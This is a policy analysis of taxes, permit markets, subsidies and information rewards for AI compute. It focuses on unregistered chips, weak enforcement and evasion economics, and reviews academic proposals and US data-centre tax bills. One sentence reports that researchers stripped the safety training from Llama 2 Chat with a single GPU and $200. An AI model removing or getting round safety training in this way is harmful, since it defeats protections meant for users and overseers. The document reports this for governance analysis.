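# Taxes, subsidies and permits for AI compute when hardware is unregistered and enforcement is weak

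## What incentive-based compute governance is and what it needs

Incentive-based compute governance uses prices and payments to influence how people use the computing power behind artificial intelligence (AI). A government could tax that computing power, cap it and let firms trade the right to use it, subsidise uses it wants to encourage, or pay for information about uses it cannot observe. No government has yet tried this on AI computing as a whole. It is hard to do because some of the machines appear on no official record, and an authority would seldom catch or punish an owner who kept a machine off the record.

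Under a hypothetical levy of 50 cents per chip-hour (one AI chip running for one hour), a firm that keeps 1,000 chips busy all year uses 8.76 million chip-hours and owes $4.38 million. If nobody has recorded 300 of those chips, the firm can save $1.31 million by leaving them off its return. The concealment cost is the money, lost performance and risk (other than the penalty) involved in keeping the chips hidden, assumed here to be worth $300,000. The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty, so a 10% chance of a $5 million fine comes to $500,000. Together these total $800,000, which is less than the saving, so a firm that cares only about money hides the chips.

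At 30 cents, the saving from hiding the chips drops to about $790,000, and the same firm declares everything. Above roughly that rate, raising the levy only makes hiding the 300 chips more profitable. The policy question is whether a price or a payment can still change how firms use AI chips when firms can hide them.

### Why governments look to compute

"Compute" means the computing power used to train or run AI systems. One can measure it in arithmetic operations, chip-hours or numbers of chips. Because chips differ in performance, writers often convert them to H100-equivalents, which measure each chip's performance relative to one H100, a data-centre processor from the American chip designer Nvidia.

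Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the first full explanation of why compute might be a good means of governing AI. Anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object, and capacity that one person is using is unavailable to anyone else. Sastry and colleagues list four properties. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it needs big buildings and a lot of electricity (a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling). Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable because people can count chips and look up their speed and memory. Its supply chain is concentrated because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the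 Dutch firm ASML builds.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) finds that a handful of factories still make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that most AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres.

For tax design, though, two of the four properties, excludability and quantifiability, are weaker than they sound. Only the person holding a chip can exclude others from using it, so a government has to act through that person and must know who they are. A chip's maximum speed is on its specification sheet, but it is much harder to learn how many operations the chip performed last year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the European, American and British approaches and finds that none has an independent technical means of checking the compute figures that developers report.

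### Prices, bans, licences and locks

An incentive changes the cost or reward of an activity and leaves the choice to the user. A ban removes that choice, as in the regime Barnett's paper sketches, where states prohibit any training run above a set amount of compute. A licence requires permission before the activity. Under an American rule in force since 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that rent more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) by the law firm Holland & Knight. A technical lock builds the rule into the machine. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, plans a bill under which each advanced chip would have to verify its own licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

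These categories overlap somewhat. A fine that a rich firm can easily absorb works much like a price. A production quota also works partly through prices. Sastry and colleagues discuss a yearly limit on the number of AI chips that manufacturers may make, and expect it to raise the price of compute for everyone, including the academics and small firms that already struggle to afford it.

The simplest incentive is a tax or fee charged per unit, such as each chip bought, chip owned, chip-hour or operation. The authority sets the price and finds out afterwards how much compute people use at that price.

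Under a tradable permit system, the authority decides how much compute can be used in total, issues permits that add up to that amount, and requires every user to hold enough to cover its own use. A firm that can cut back cheaply sells its spare permits to one that can't, and the market sets the price.

Subsidies pay for uses of compute that the government wants more of. Several governments already give researchers cheap or free time on public supercomputers. Sastry and colleagues suggest also targeting particular technologies, for example by subsidising the cost of running AI models that defend computer networks. They note that many economists would prefer governments to give cash rather than compute.

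The last member, a reward for information, pays somebody for telling the authority what it doesn't know. That might be a share of the recovered tax for an employee who reports undeclared machines. (The literature also speaks of a "safety tax", which is something else entirely: the extra cost of building an AI system safely, which no government collects.)

### Hardware on no register

In this report, registered hardware means chips whose owner and location are on record with an authority, so that it can charge, pay or inspect the owner. Unregistered hardware means chips that can do the regulated work but are not on such a record. It has four main sources, only one of which necessarily involves breaking a law.

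The most obvious gap in a register is the existing stock of chips. A register that opens next year will miss every chip sold before then unless its owner comes forward. Barnett judges it considerably easier to track new production, which involves few factories, than to find chips already distributed. This problem shrinks slowly as faster chips arrive and old ones lose value.

Another category is chips below a threshold, since any workable scheme exempts small operators. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests requiring registration for data centres that draw more than one megawatt, or about 1,000 H100s. The firm in the example above is almost exactly at that threshold, and two sites half the size would each fall below it. A fixed threshold also covers less over time. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given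 level of AI capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at a factor of 3, a training job that takes 1,000 chips today would take fewer than 40 in three years.

Most proposals deliberately exclude consumer chips, such as the graphics cards in gaming computers. Sastry and colleagues want rules to leave these chips alone as far as possible, because monitoring ordinary people's computers would intrude too much on privacy and economic freedom. They accept that compute rules therefore can't reliably reach small-scale uses, some of them harmful. In one case they cite, researchers stripped the safety training out of Llama 2 Chat, a model from Meta, with a single graphics processor and $200. Sastry and colleagues call compute of this kind "ungovernable", meaning that rules should not target it, either because they would fail or because they would do too much collateral damage. This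 policy judgement is separate from whether a chip is registered, which is a matter of record.

Finally, smuggled chips would be the hardest for a tax collector to find, since, as Barnett points out, they may lack the formal records that investigators would otherwise follow. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview for a Georgetown University research centre, cites one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, in breach of American export controls. Infobae reports that Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the diversion "insignificant" next to the computing capacity China already has. Nvidia has an obvious interest in that reading, but an estimate of a hidden trade also deserves some caution.

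The firm's calculation depends on whether using the 300 unrecorded chips is lawful. If the chips are exempt, the firm risks no fine and has nothing to conceal, so only the inconvenience of using them deters it. Economists call the movement of activity from the regulated to the unregulated part of a market "leakage", and it can happen without anyone cheating.

No general register of AI chips seems to exist today, but the evidence is mostly American, and a national register elsewhere could have been missed. Sastry and colleagues raised the idea of an international register in 2024. A year later, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* still described a central record of chip owners and locations as something for governments to build, and thought they could do it in under a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have manufacturers register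 each chip when it is made, with later entries for every transfer, location and declared purpose. The United States required companies to report large AI clusters under an executive order of October 2023, which a new order revoked in January 2025.

A narrower measure may come next. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad, but not for chips that never leave America. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March 2026 text, which gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

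Nvidia will now require some overseas cloud companies to use its own tracking tool. The company says the tool covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so the tool covers roughly one in 200.

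Missing records would matter less if an authority could reliably find and punish evaders. Enforcement is weak when the chance of detection, the penalty, or both are low. The closest evidence comes from export controls. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency responsible for them, as so short of resources that cracking down on smuggling has proved almost impossible. Tao Burga, of the think tank Institute for Progress, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the bureau has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after export. These judgements may not fully apply to a domestic tax office, which would have more staff and nearer targets.

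### What the authority has to know

Monitoring involves three separate tasks: detecting the hardware, measuring how much its owner uses it, and finding out what they use it for. Some instruments need more monitoring than others.

To charge a yearly fee on each chip, the authority needs to know only that the chip exists and who owns it, not how it is used. But the fee is the same whether the chip is idle or busy, so once the owner has paid, the fee gives no reason to run the chip less.

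The chip-hour levy also requires knowing how much the chips are used. This is easier than it sounds for rented chips, because cloud companies often bill by the chip-hour anyway and a tax authority could ask for the invoices. Sastry and colleagues observe that most AI development takes place on chips rented from these companies. With such third-party reporting, where someone else supplies information about a taxpayer, the taxpayer's word is no longer the only evidence. Ansari rates billing records as usable now, but notes that they don't cover machines a firm keeps on its own premises and that no provider can add up what a customer rents from its competitors. Electricity meters offer a rough cross-check on owned machines, though their readings don't show whether the power was used for AI or, say, a climate simulation.

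A subsidy for safety research needs all three, because the authority has to know that the recipient used the chips and used them for safety research. Establishing what the chips were used for is the hardest of these tasks, since a chip receives only low-level instructions that carry no label of purpose. Software can recover some of this information. Ansari reports classifiers that distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model when the operator cooperated. Nobody has tested them systematically against an operator who disguises the work. Even a perfect classifier of this kind could only identify the work as training, and the paying agency would still need to find out whether the training served safety or the firm's next product.

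Subsidies have one advantage when hardware is unregistered, because people who want money have a reason to come forward with evidence, while people who owe it have a reason to keep quiet. Applicants may still exaggerate, or run the subsidised research on declared chips and the rest of their business on undeclared ones. Rewards for information work somewhat differently, because they pay for knowledge that the other instruments depend on, and the authority then only has to check the tip.

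### Four meanings of "effective"

People who say that a compute tax or subsidy would work can mean at least four things: that it would reduce total compute use, make that use safer, raise revenue, or help the regulator learn more about who has which chips and what they do with them. Use becomes safer when more compute goes to careful developers or protective purposes and less to reckless ones.

The firm with 1,000 chips shows that a levy can do well on one of these measures and badly on others. With 300 chips hidden, the 50-cent levy still raises $3.07 million, which a finance ministry could reasonably call a success. But total use hasn't changed, and the regulator sees less than it would under a free and compulsory register, because the levy gave the firm a reason to hide chips. Safety may have suffered too, if the firm moved the work an inspector would most want to see onto the hidden chips.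 Paying owners to register their chips would have nearly the opposite effects. It would improve visibility, cost the government money, and possibly increase total use, since the payment makes owning chips cheaper.

The aims also inherently conflict. A tax that sharply reduces compute use shrinks its own tax base, and a subsidy for safe uses increases total use unless other uses shrink. Total use is the easiest of the four aims to misread, because declared chip-hours will fall after almost any levy, whether firms compute less or only declare less, and the tax returns look the same in both cases.

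## The proposals and what each would have to measure

Most published proposals put the charge on something that already leaves a commercial record, such as an invoice, a company's accounts or an electricity bill. They are therefore fairly cheap to administer, but tend to miss computing that nobody sells.

### Taxing what AI models produce

AI companies commonly bill business customers by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a percentage surcharge on those bills. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the rate is 10%, the AI company would pay the government 10 cents. The surcharge would apply only to sales to final users, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be untaxed. AI companies below a revenue threshold would also be exempt.

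Irwin and colleagues want their tax to replace the revenue that governments would lose if AI took over paid work. They also want countries without an AI industry to get a share, so companies would owe the tax where their customers are. A company with Greek users would owe tax in Greece wherever its servers stood. This would prevent one kind of leakage, because a company could not lower its tax by moving its data centre.

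The cloud company whose machines run the model would do the checking, since it already logs what its customers use. The checking would have up to three stages.

The first step is a black-box check, in which the auditor sees the logs and the text but not the model's inner workings, and tries to confirm the token count from outside. This is hard because the same sentence can break into tokens in several valid ways, a seller can secretly substitute a cheaper model, and models that reason before answering produce tokens that the auditor never sees. Irwin and colleagues hope that researchers will develop watermarks, or secure areas on the chip that can verify a count.

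If that check fails, the cloud company applies a norm, a standard charge based on the average use of that type of model. Norway, they note, uses norm taxes against evasion. The auditor then needs to know only which model ran and how often. A norm works well against a company that declares almost nothing, but badly against one whose use is far above average. If the typical run takes 1,000 tokens and a company's runs take 3,000, the norm charges it a third of what it owes, so it has a reason to fail the first check.

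The last resort is a white-box audit, where the law obliges the company to show outside auditors how the model generated its output. Companies would resist this to protect their intellectual property. Irwin and colleagues concede that neither of the earlier stages works yet, so for now every audit would have to be white-box. They nevertheless rate the token tax "high" for auditability in their comparison of taxes, which seems generous. The arrangement also assumes that the auditor is somewhat independent of the taxpayer. Where one company owns both the cloud and the model, Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to the combined firm, which would then be auditing itself.

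Some of this difficulty may be avoidable. A tax charged as a percentage of the bill is essentially a sales tax, so a tax office mainly needs the seller's total sales. Token counts matter more when customers aren't billed by the token, as with a flat monthly subscription.

A company that downloads an openly available model and runs it on its own machines is harder to cover. It buys no tokens and rents no cloud computing, so there is no sale to tax and no supplier for an auditor to question. Irwin and colleagues call this a core issue for their framework and suggest research into hardware-based monitoring and the international chip register that Sastry and colleagues proposed. Their tax is designed to use billing records, but it would still need that register, which does not yet exist, to reach such companies.

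Irwin and colleagues also compare their token tax with a tax on floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps that a chip performs. They accept that operations may be easier to audit, but object mainly that operations are a poor measure of economic value. Suppose a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and an improvement later halves the operations needed. The model still displaces as much paid work and the token tax stays the same, but the operations tax falls by half.

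That is a good argument for taxing tokens if the goal is to replace lost taxes on wages. If the goal is to reduce compute use, it favors the operations tax, which, unlike the token tax, rewards the company for the improvement. A token tax also leaves out training, which produces nothing to sell until it is over. Irwin and colleagues are open to combining the two taxes.

### Capping compute and trading permits

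*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes capping the power that large companies use for inference (running finished models for users), to reduce AI companies' energy use and give smaller competitors a better chance. The proposal leaves training uncapped because Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap on it would damage research. Companies above a set number of operations would receive free allowances each year and could sell or save any they didn't need. Companies that exceeded the allowances they held would face harsh penalties.

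The allowances are free because Bornstein and Bedi expect companies to move abroad if they have to buy them, which they call "AI leakage". Each company's allocation is

A = O × B × C

where O is the number of operations it performs, B is a benchmark for energy per operation, and C is an adjustment that the regulator can raise to reward clean power or lower to punish past violations. A company that uses less energy per operation than the benchmark has allowances left over to sell.

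Bornstein and Bedi offer a proof that companies would compute less under this system. In their model, a company gains from using more operations, x, because its AI's error falls in proportion to 1/x^k, where k measures how quickly. Each operation costs an amount a. Without a scheme, the company's best choice is

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

If allowances trade at a price b per operation, the cost of each operation becomes a + b, and the best choice falls to

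x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

With k equal to 1 and a permit price equal to the running cost, use falls by about 29%.

This proof treats a company's allocation as fixed, but the allocation formula makes it grow with the company's own computing. An extra operation uses up allowances now and earns new ones later. For a company at the benchmark, with C equal to 1, the two effects cancel out (apart from the delay), and the incentive to compute less disappears.

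Suppose two companies each perform 100 operations, one using 1 unit of energy per operation and the other 0.8. With the benchmark at the average, 0.9, each receives 90 allowances. The first needs 100 and the second needs 80, so the second sells its spare 10 to the first, and both compute as much as before. A stricter benchmark would create a shortage, but companies could meet it by using less energy per operation rather than by computing less. The scheme as described is therefore an efficiency standard with trading, which may suit its environmental aim well but is much weaker as a limit on compute.

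The regulator would need to measure the number of operations, the energy they use, and the split between inference and training, since only inference counts. Bornstein and Bedi do not propose a system for monitoring any of this. A company would gain by reporting inference as training, and no one has systematically tested whether the classifiers that Ansari reviews can detect inference disguised as training.

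Unregistered machines could even earn their owner money. Suppose the firm with 1,000 chips reports all its operations but the electricity used by only 700 of them. It appears to use 30% less energy per operation than it really does. If its true efficiency matches the benchmark, it can sell nearly a third of its allowances.

Their survey of alternatives includes a deposit, which may suit weak enforcement better. A developer would pay before training a model and get the money back with interest if the model caused no safety problems within a set period. The refund gives the developer a reason to stay visible. The authority still has to collect the deposit first, and would probably have to do that when somebody buys the chips.

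A second permit scheme targets safety more directly. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article, Christoph proposes a cap on the compute used in high-stakes training runs. Developers would buy permits at auction and trade them. Independent evaluations would set a multiplier, so that a developer with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run than one with weak safeguards.

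Under this proposal, the regulator must learn that a training run is taking place, how much compute it uses and how safe the developer is. Safety is hard to assess in time, because the model that evaluators would most like to test doesn't exist until the run is over. The regulator would have to rely on the developer's earlier record or settle the payment after the run.

Christoph relies on random audits and escalating penalties to make compliance cheaper than evasion. He gives no figures, but an example shows how large the fines would have to be. Suppose a run uses 10 million chip-hours, permits cost 50 cents per chip-hour and hiding the run costs $1 million. With a multiplier of 1, the developer owes $5 million, so hiding the run saves $4 million after the cost of concealment. If the chance of detection is 10%, the fine has to exceed $40 million, eight times the sum owed. The threshold falls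 to $8 million if the chance is 50%.

If the same developer had weak safeguards and a multiplier of 2, it would owe $10 million, and the fine needed to deter hiding at a 10% chance of detection would rise to $90 million. The multiplier therefore gives the strongest reason to hide to developers with weak safeguards, whom the regulator most needs to see. Escalating fines for repeat violations help only a little, because they matter only to a developer that expects to be caught more than once. A developer that hides five runs, with a 10% chance of detection each time, has about an 8% chance of being caught more than once.

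A random audit also has to draw from a list of sites. Auditing more often doesn't make an unlisted site more likely to be selected, so only a tip or some other kind of detection will find it. Christoph's claim is believable for rented compute, which leaves billing records, but for unregistered hardware it depends on someone having already found the hardware. Developers might also avoid the threshold without hiding anything, by splitting a large job into pieces that each fall below it, as Christoph acknowledges.

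### What to put the tax on

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give three reasons for taxing AI that aren't specific to any one scheme. A tax can put a price on harm, move money to the people AI leaves worse off, or pay for oversight.

The case for pricing harm is weakest for catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems. Ideally, the rate equals the damage that one more unit of the activity causes. Faivre and Cen describe the probability and expected harm of these risks as inherently speculative, so nobody can work out the right rate. They suggest that where harm would be irreversible, a tax should apply early, at development rather than use.

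A tax meant to pay for oversight doesn't need a correct rate. Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology at least $55 million for AI research in the 2026 financial year, with up to $10 million for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. A small tax could raise many times that amount, even if companies paid it and changed nothing. But Faivre and Cen point out that the money reaches the overseers only if the law reserves it for them.

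They also argue that governments could set up such a tax fairly quickly. Tax offices already have auditors, and they can check new returns against the records they hold on many AI firms. This advantage is greatest for firms that already file honest returns.

They list many measurement problems. Officials would struggle to separate AI from other computing, to trace a harm to a particular company, and to decide who in a long chain of developers, cloud companies and users should pay. They also warn that companies could use loopholes, stay just below thresholds or move work to places with lower taxes. Their comparison of three possible taxes on data-centre use makes these problems more concrete.

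A tax on tokens or other sales of AI services leaves out the development of new models and may push companies toward computing that involves no such sale. A tax on purchases of data-centre time covers both training and inference, but large companies can avoid it by building their own data centres. Faivre and Cen therefore propose taxing internal use as well. Since internal use has no price, that tax would have to be a fixed amount per unit of use, and the authority would need to know what machines a company has and how long they run.

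The remaining option is an excise, or targeted tax, on the electricity and water that data centres consume, both of which utilities already meter. The data-centre operator would pay the tax and might pass it on to the AI company. Limiting the tax to AI would again require distinguishing AI from other computing, so Faivre and Cen suggest taxing all data-centre activity if the concern is pressure on local resources. This approach has a considerable advantage when hardware is unregistered, because unregistered chips still draw power and the authority needs to know only that the building is a data centre.

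### The bills in Congress

American lawmakers have mostly chosen tax bases that accountants or utilities can measure. The most developed plan comes from Ron Wyden, the Oregon Democrat who will chair the Senate Finance Committee in 2027. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, which the committee's Democratic staff published in August 2026, describes a tax at a "low single-digit rate" on the gross receipts of data centres in the United States. The operator, meaning whoever runs the facility and can sell its services, would pay the tax. Wyden released draft legislation on 23 October, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026). The draft does not specify the rates, but data centres that serve hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, would face a higher one, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's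 *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026).

The staff paper addresses avoidance more thoroughly than most of the academic proposals do. When a company runs its AI service in its own data centre, no payment changes hands, so there are no receipts to tax. The staff would estimate the data centre's minimum receipts by adding part of the cost of the buildings and machines to a year's rent, wages and electricity, then applying a profit margin typical of the technology industry. The operator would pay tax on that estimate or on actual receipts, whichever was larger.

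If the company left machines off its books, the estimate would be lower. But it would still include what the company spent on electricity and wages to run them, and a large company would have to hide the machines from its accountants and lenders as well as the tax office.

The staff suggest limiting this safeguard to operators with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets and to facilities that provide more than half their services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on them. The tax leaves out small local operators, unless they sell to a hyperscaler, and small in-house computer departments of businesses that don't sell AI or cloud services. A manufacturer running an open model for its own staff could therefore lawfully owe nothing, as it would under a token tax.

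Older equipment gets partial relief. For all but the largest companies, a data centre with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would pay 20% less. This weakens the tax on existing chips, but it may make older equipment more visible, because an owner who wants the reduction has to show that equipment to the tax office.

The staff leave open how to treat data centres abroad that serve American customers. For data centres in space, they would withhold tax from the American customer's payment, and the same method could in principle work for data centres in foreign countries. The tax President Trump has announced on data centres abroad would face the same practical limit, because American officials can inspect an American customer's payments far more easily than machines in another country.

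Other senators would tax different things. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposes a 10% tax on data centres' gross revenue, according to Mayer Brown. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, would impose a 100% tax on the state and local incentives that large AI data centres receive, according to the law firm Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). Moreno's tax base is probably the easiest to measure, because the governments that grant the incentives know what they gave. But his tax wouldn't put a price on computing, and a data centre that takes no incentives would pay nothing.

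Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, has introduced the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would charge data centres above one megawatt 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Virginia has enacted a tax on data-centre electricity, which TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) calls the first in the nation.

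These charges are small compared with the levy in the earlier example. An H100 draws about 1.25 kilowatts, according to Sastry and colleagues, so Salinas's tax comes to a little over 1 cent per chip-hour. Assuming a chip rents for $2 an hour, a 3% receipts tax comes to 6 cents and Gallego's 10% tax to 20 cents. The firm with 1,000 chips starts hiding some of them when the charge reaches about 30 cents per chip-hour, so on these assumptions it would declare all of its chips under any of the three taxes and have little reason to compute less.

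The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that favours lower taxes, argues that a tax on revenue takes the largest share of profit from operators with thin margins. A 3% tax takes a tenth of the profit of a company with a 30% margin, but three-fifths of the profit of one with a 5% margin. The second company has much more reason to look for ways to avoid the tax, and an average across companies can hide this difference.

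The bills also differ greatly in the size of facility they cover. The Clean Cloud Act, an emissions fee that Senator Sheldon Whitehouse proposed in 2025, would start at 100 kilowatts, according to Cointelegraph's *US Senate bill threatens crypto, AI data centers with fees*. That is about 80 H100s, before counting any power for cooling. Salinas's threshold of one megawatt is about 800. TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* reports that a bill that has passed the Senate would make data centres above 20 megawatts, or about 16,000 H100s, pay more of the cost of expanding the grid. Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, whose main purpose is to withdraw a tax break, would require operators to report electricity and water use above 25 megawatts, or about 20,000 H100s. These reports would form a partial register of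 large sites, but not of the chips inside them.

If the law counts each site separately, the firm with 1,000 chips could escape Salinas's tax by splitting them between two sites, just as it could escape a registration threshold.

None of these thresholds reflects how dangerous the computing might be. Wyden's staff justify the tax by pointing to higher energy prices, drained resources and upheaval at work, and Wyden wants the revenue to go first to people whom AI harms economically. A company would pay the same tax on a kilowatt-hour used to test a model for safety as on one used for reckless training. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that the debate has jumped to "which tax?" before lawmakers have settled on a goal.

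By early December 2026, none of the federal bills had become law. Mayer Brown expects their sponsors to reintroduce them in January. It thinks a data-centre tax is unlikely to pass on its own, but sees a real chance that Congress will attach one to a larger bill, such as the renewal of highway funding.

The table sets out what each of the main instruments would require.

| Instrument | Base | Monitoring task | Effect of unregistered hardware |
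|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax (Irwin and colleagues) | Price of tokens sold to final users | Check sales, token counts and model type | Companies running open models on their own machines pay nothing |
| AI cap-and-trade (Bornstein and Bedi) | Power used for inference | Measure operations and energy, and separate inference from training | Hidden electricity use makes a company look efficient and leaves it allowances to sell |
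| Risk-weighted permits (Christoph) | Compute in high-stakes training runs, adjusted for risk | Find each run, measure it and evaluate the developer | Random audits miss unlisted sites, and riskier developers gain more by hiding |
| Tax on compute purchases (Faivre and Cen) | Spending on data-centre time | Check cloud invoices | Owned machines escape unless the tax also covers internal use |
| Receipts tax (Wyden, Gallego) | Data-centre revenue; in Wyden's plan, an estimated minimum for the largest companies | Check accounts and, for the estimate, assets and running costs | Undeclared machines reduce the estimate; Wyden's plan exempts small in-house facilities |
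| Electricity tax (Salinas, Virginia) | Kilowatt-hours | Read meters and identify data centres | Unrecorded chips still pay at a known site; under Salinas's bill, small sites are exempt |
| Tax on incentives (Moreno) | State and local incentives | Check government records | None, unless the owner receives incentives |

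## Economic theory: how evasion changes a tax, a permit market and a subsidy

The firm with 1,000 chips could only choose whether to hide 300 of them or none. Most operators can choose how many chips to hide, and they can also respond to a tax by computing less. Economists have studied both choices for decades, though for crime, income tax and pollution rather than for AI. Their most useful result is that operators can evade a large part of a tax on computing and still cut their total use by as much as if they had paid it in full, which isn't true of a tradable permit scheme.

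### How much an operator hides

The modern theory begins with *Crime and punishment* (Becker 1968), which analysed law-breaking as a decision made by weighing costs against benefits. A government can deter an offence by making the punishment harsher or by spending more on police and courts, which raises the chance of conviction. Since police and courts cost money, the cheapest policy for society as a whole leaves some crime undeterred, as Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*. *Income tax evasion* (Allingham and Sandmo 1972) applied the same reasoning to a taxpayer who decides how much income to declare without knowing whether the tax office will check.

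For a levy on compute, let t be the tax per chip-hour, p the chance of detection, and F the penalty for each hidden hour, including the unpaid tax. Let u be the number of hours the operator hides, and c'(u) the cost of concealing one more. Declaring an hour costs t. Hiding it costs the expected penalty plus the extra concealment. The operator therefore keeps hiding hours until

pF + c'(u) = t

The marginal concealment cost c'(u) rises with u, because an operator that hides more machines needs more staff, suppliers and customers to keep quiet. Nobody outside these firms knows how steeply it rises for AI chips, although the resale prices of smuggled chips give some indication.

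Sandmo (2002), in *Efficient Environmental Policy with Imperfect Compliance*, considers a polluter who faces a fixed chance of inspection and a fixed penalty per unreported unit. The polluter reports nothing if the expected penalty is below the tax and everything if it is above. Sandmo gets a more gradual response by assuming that the fine per unit grows with the size of the fraud. Rising concealment costs have the same effect.

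### Why a tax can survive evasion

Suppose that operators in a small hypothetical market want 350 − 100 × P thousand chip-hours a month, where P is the full price of an hour in dollars. Renting a chip costs $2.00 an hour, so without a tax they use 150,000 hours a month. The government then taxes each hour at 50 cents. The chance of detection is 5%, the penalty is $4 per hidden hour, and concealing one more hour costs 0.01u dollars, where u is the number of hours already hidden, in thousands.

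The expected penalty is 20 cents, so operators save money by hiding hours until concealing one more hour costs another 30 cents, which happens at 30,000 hidden hours. Total use falls to 100,000 hours, of which the operators declare 70,000.

Total use falls by as much as it would under perfect enforcement. The operators have already hidden every hour that they could hide for less than 50 cents, so one more hour will cost them 50 cents on top of the rent whether they declare it or hide it. That brings the full price of the hour to $2.50, and at that price they want 100,000 hours.

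If the authority doubles the chance of detection to 10%, the expected penalty rises to 40 cents and the operators hide only 10,000 hours. They declare 20,000 more hours than before, which raises monthly revenue (before fines) from $35,000 to $45,000, but they still use 100,000 hours in total.

Harford (1978), in *Firm behavior under imperfectly enforceable pollution standards and taxes*, derived this separation for pollution. How much a firm emits depends on the tax rate, and how much of that it reports depends on enforcement. Sandmo also points out that the cuts still come from the firms that can make them most cheaply, even if firms disagree about their chances of getting caught, because every firm weighs its last unit of emissions against the same tax.

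The separation holds only while operators still declare some of their hours. If concealment became much cheaper, so that hiding one more hour cost 0.002u, even the 100,000th hour would cost only 40 cents to hide, including the expected penalty, and operators would hide everything. The cost of hiding, rather than the tax, would then determine use, which would settle at about 108,000 hours, where one more hidden hour costs about 42 cents on top of the rent. The levy would raise only fines, and increasing it further would have no effect. Doubling the chance of detection would cut use to 100,000 hours, and operators would declare half of them.

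This condition also applies to each operator separately, which matters a great deal when the law exempts some hardware. If exempt operators account for a third of demand, their use stays at 50,000 hours while everyone else's falls from 100,000 to about 67,000. Total use then falls from 150,000 hours to about 117,000, and it falls less if customers can move their work to exempt operators.

The result also depends on what triggers an audit. It holds if the chance of detection is constant or depends only on how much an operator hides. It fails if total use also affects that chance, for instance because large sites are easier to notice. An operator hiding 30,000 hours would owe $120,000 if caught. If running and declaring another 1,000 hours raised the chance of detection by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected penalty would rise by $120, or 12 cents for each extra hour. The operator would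 then cut its use by more than it would in response to the tax alone. It would cut its use by less if the authority mainly audited suspiciously low returns, because each extra declared hour would make an audit less likely. Sandmo finds no general reason to expect either effect to dominate.

### Why a cap leaks

Now suppose the authority replaces the tax with 100,000 permits, each good for one chip-hour. With perfect compliance, the permits would trade at 50 cents and total use would be 100,000 hours, as under the tax.

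With the original concealment costs and a 5% chance of detection, operators facing a 50-cent permit price would hide 30,000 hours and buy only 70,000 permits. That would leave 30,000 permits unsold, so the price falls, and operators hide less and compute more. The market settles at 35 cents, where operators use 115,000 hours, hide 15,000 of them and buy permits for the other 100,000.

When the authority sets the price through a tax, evasion reduces the amount of compute that operators declare. A cap fixes the declared amount, so total use exceeds that amount by whatever operators hide.

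Malik (1990) gives the general version in *Markets for Pollution Control when Firms Are Noncompliant*. At any given permit price, a firm that cheats may pollute no more than an honest one, as in Harford's tax result. But cheating changes how many permits firms want to buy, which changes the price for everyone and therefore total pollution. Cheating lowers the price if audits are random or depend only on the size of the violation. Malik couldn't rule out a higher price in other cases, for example if holding more permits made an audit less likely.

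Enforcement therefore matters more for a cap. At a 10% chance of detection, the permit price in the example rises to 45 cents, operators hide only 5,000 hours, and total use falls from 115,000 to 105,000. (Researchers have tested whether a permit market can work under weak enforcement in an emissions-trading trial in Surat, India.)

A minimum price would bring total use back to 100,000 hours. If the authority refused to sell permits for less than 50 cents, it would sell only 70,000 of them, and the cap would in effect become a tax. Free allowances, which Bornstein and Bedi prefer, would rule out a minimum price unless the authority also bought back the surplus.

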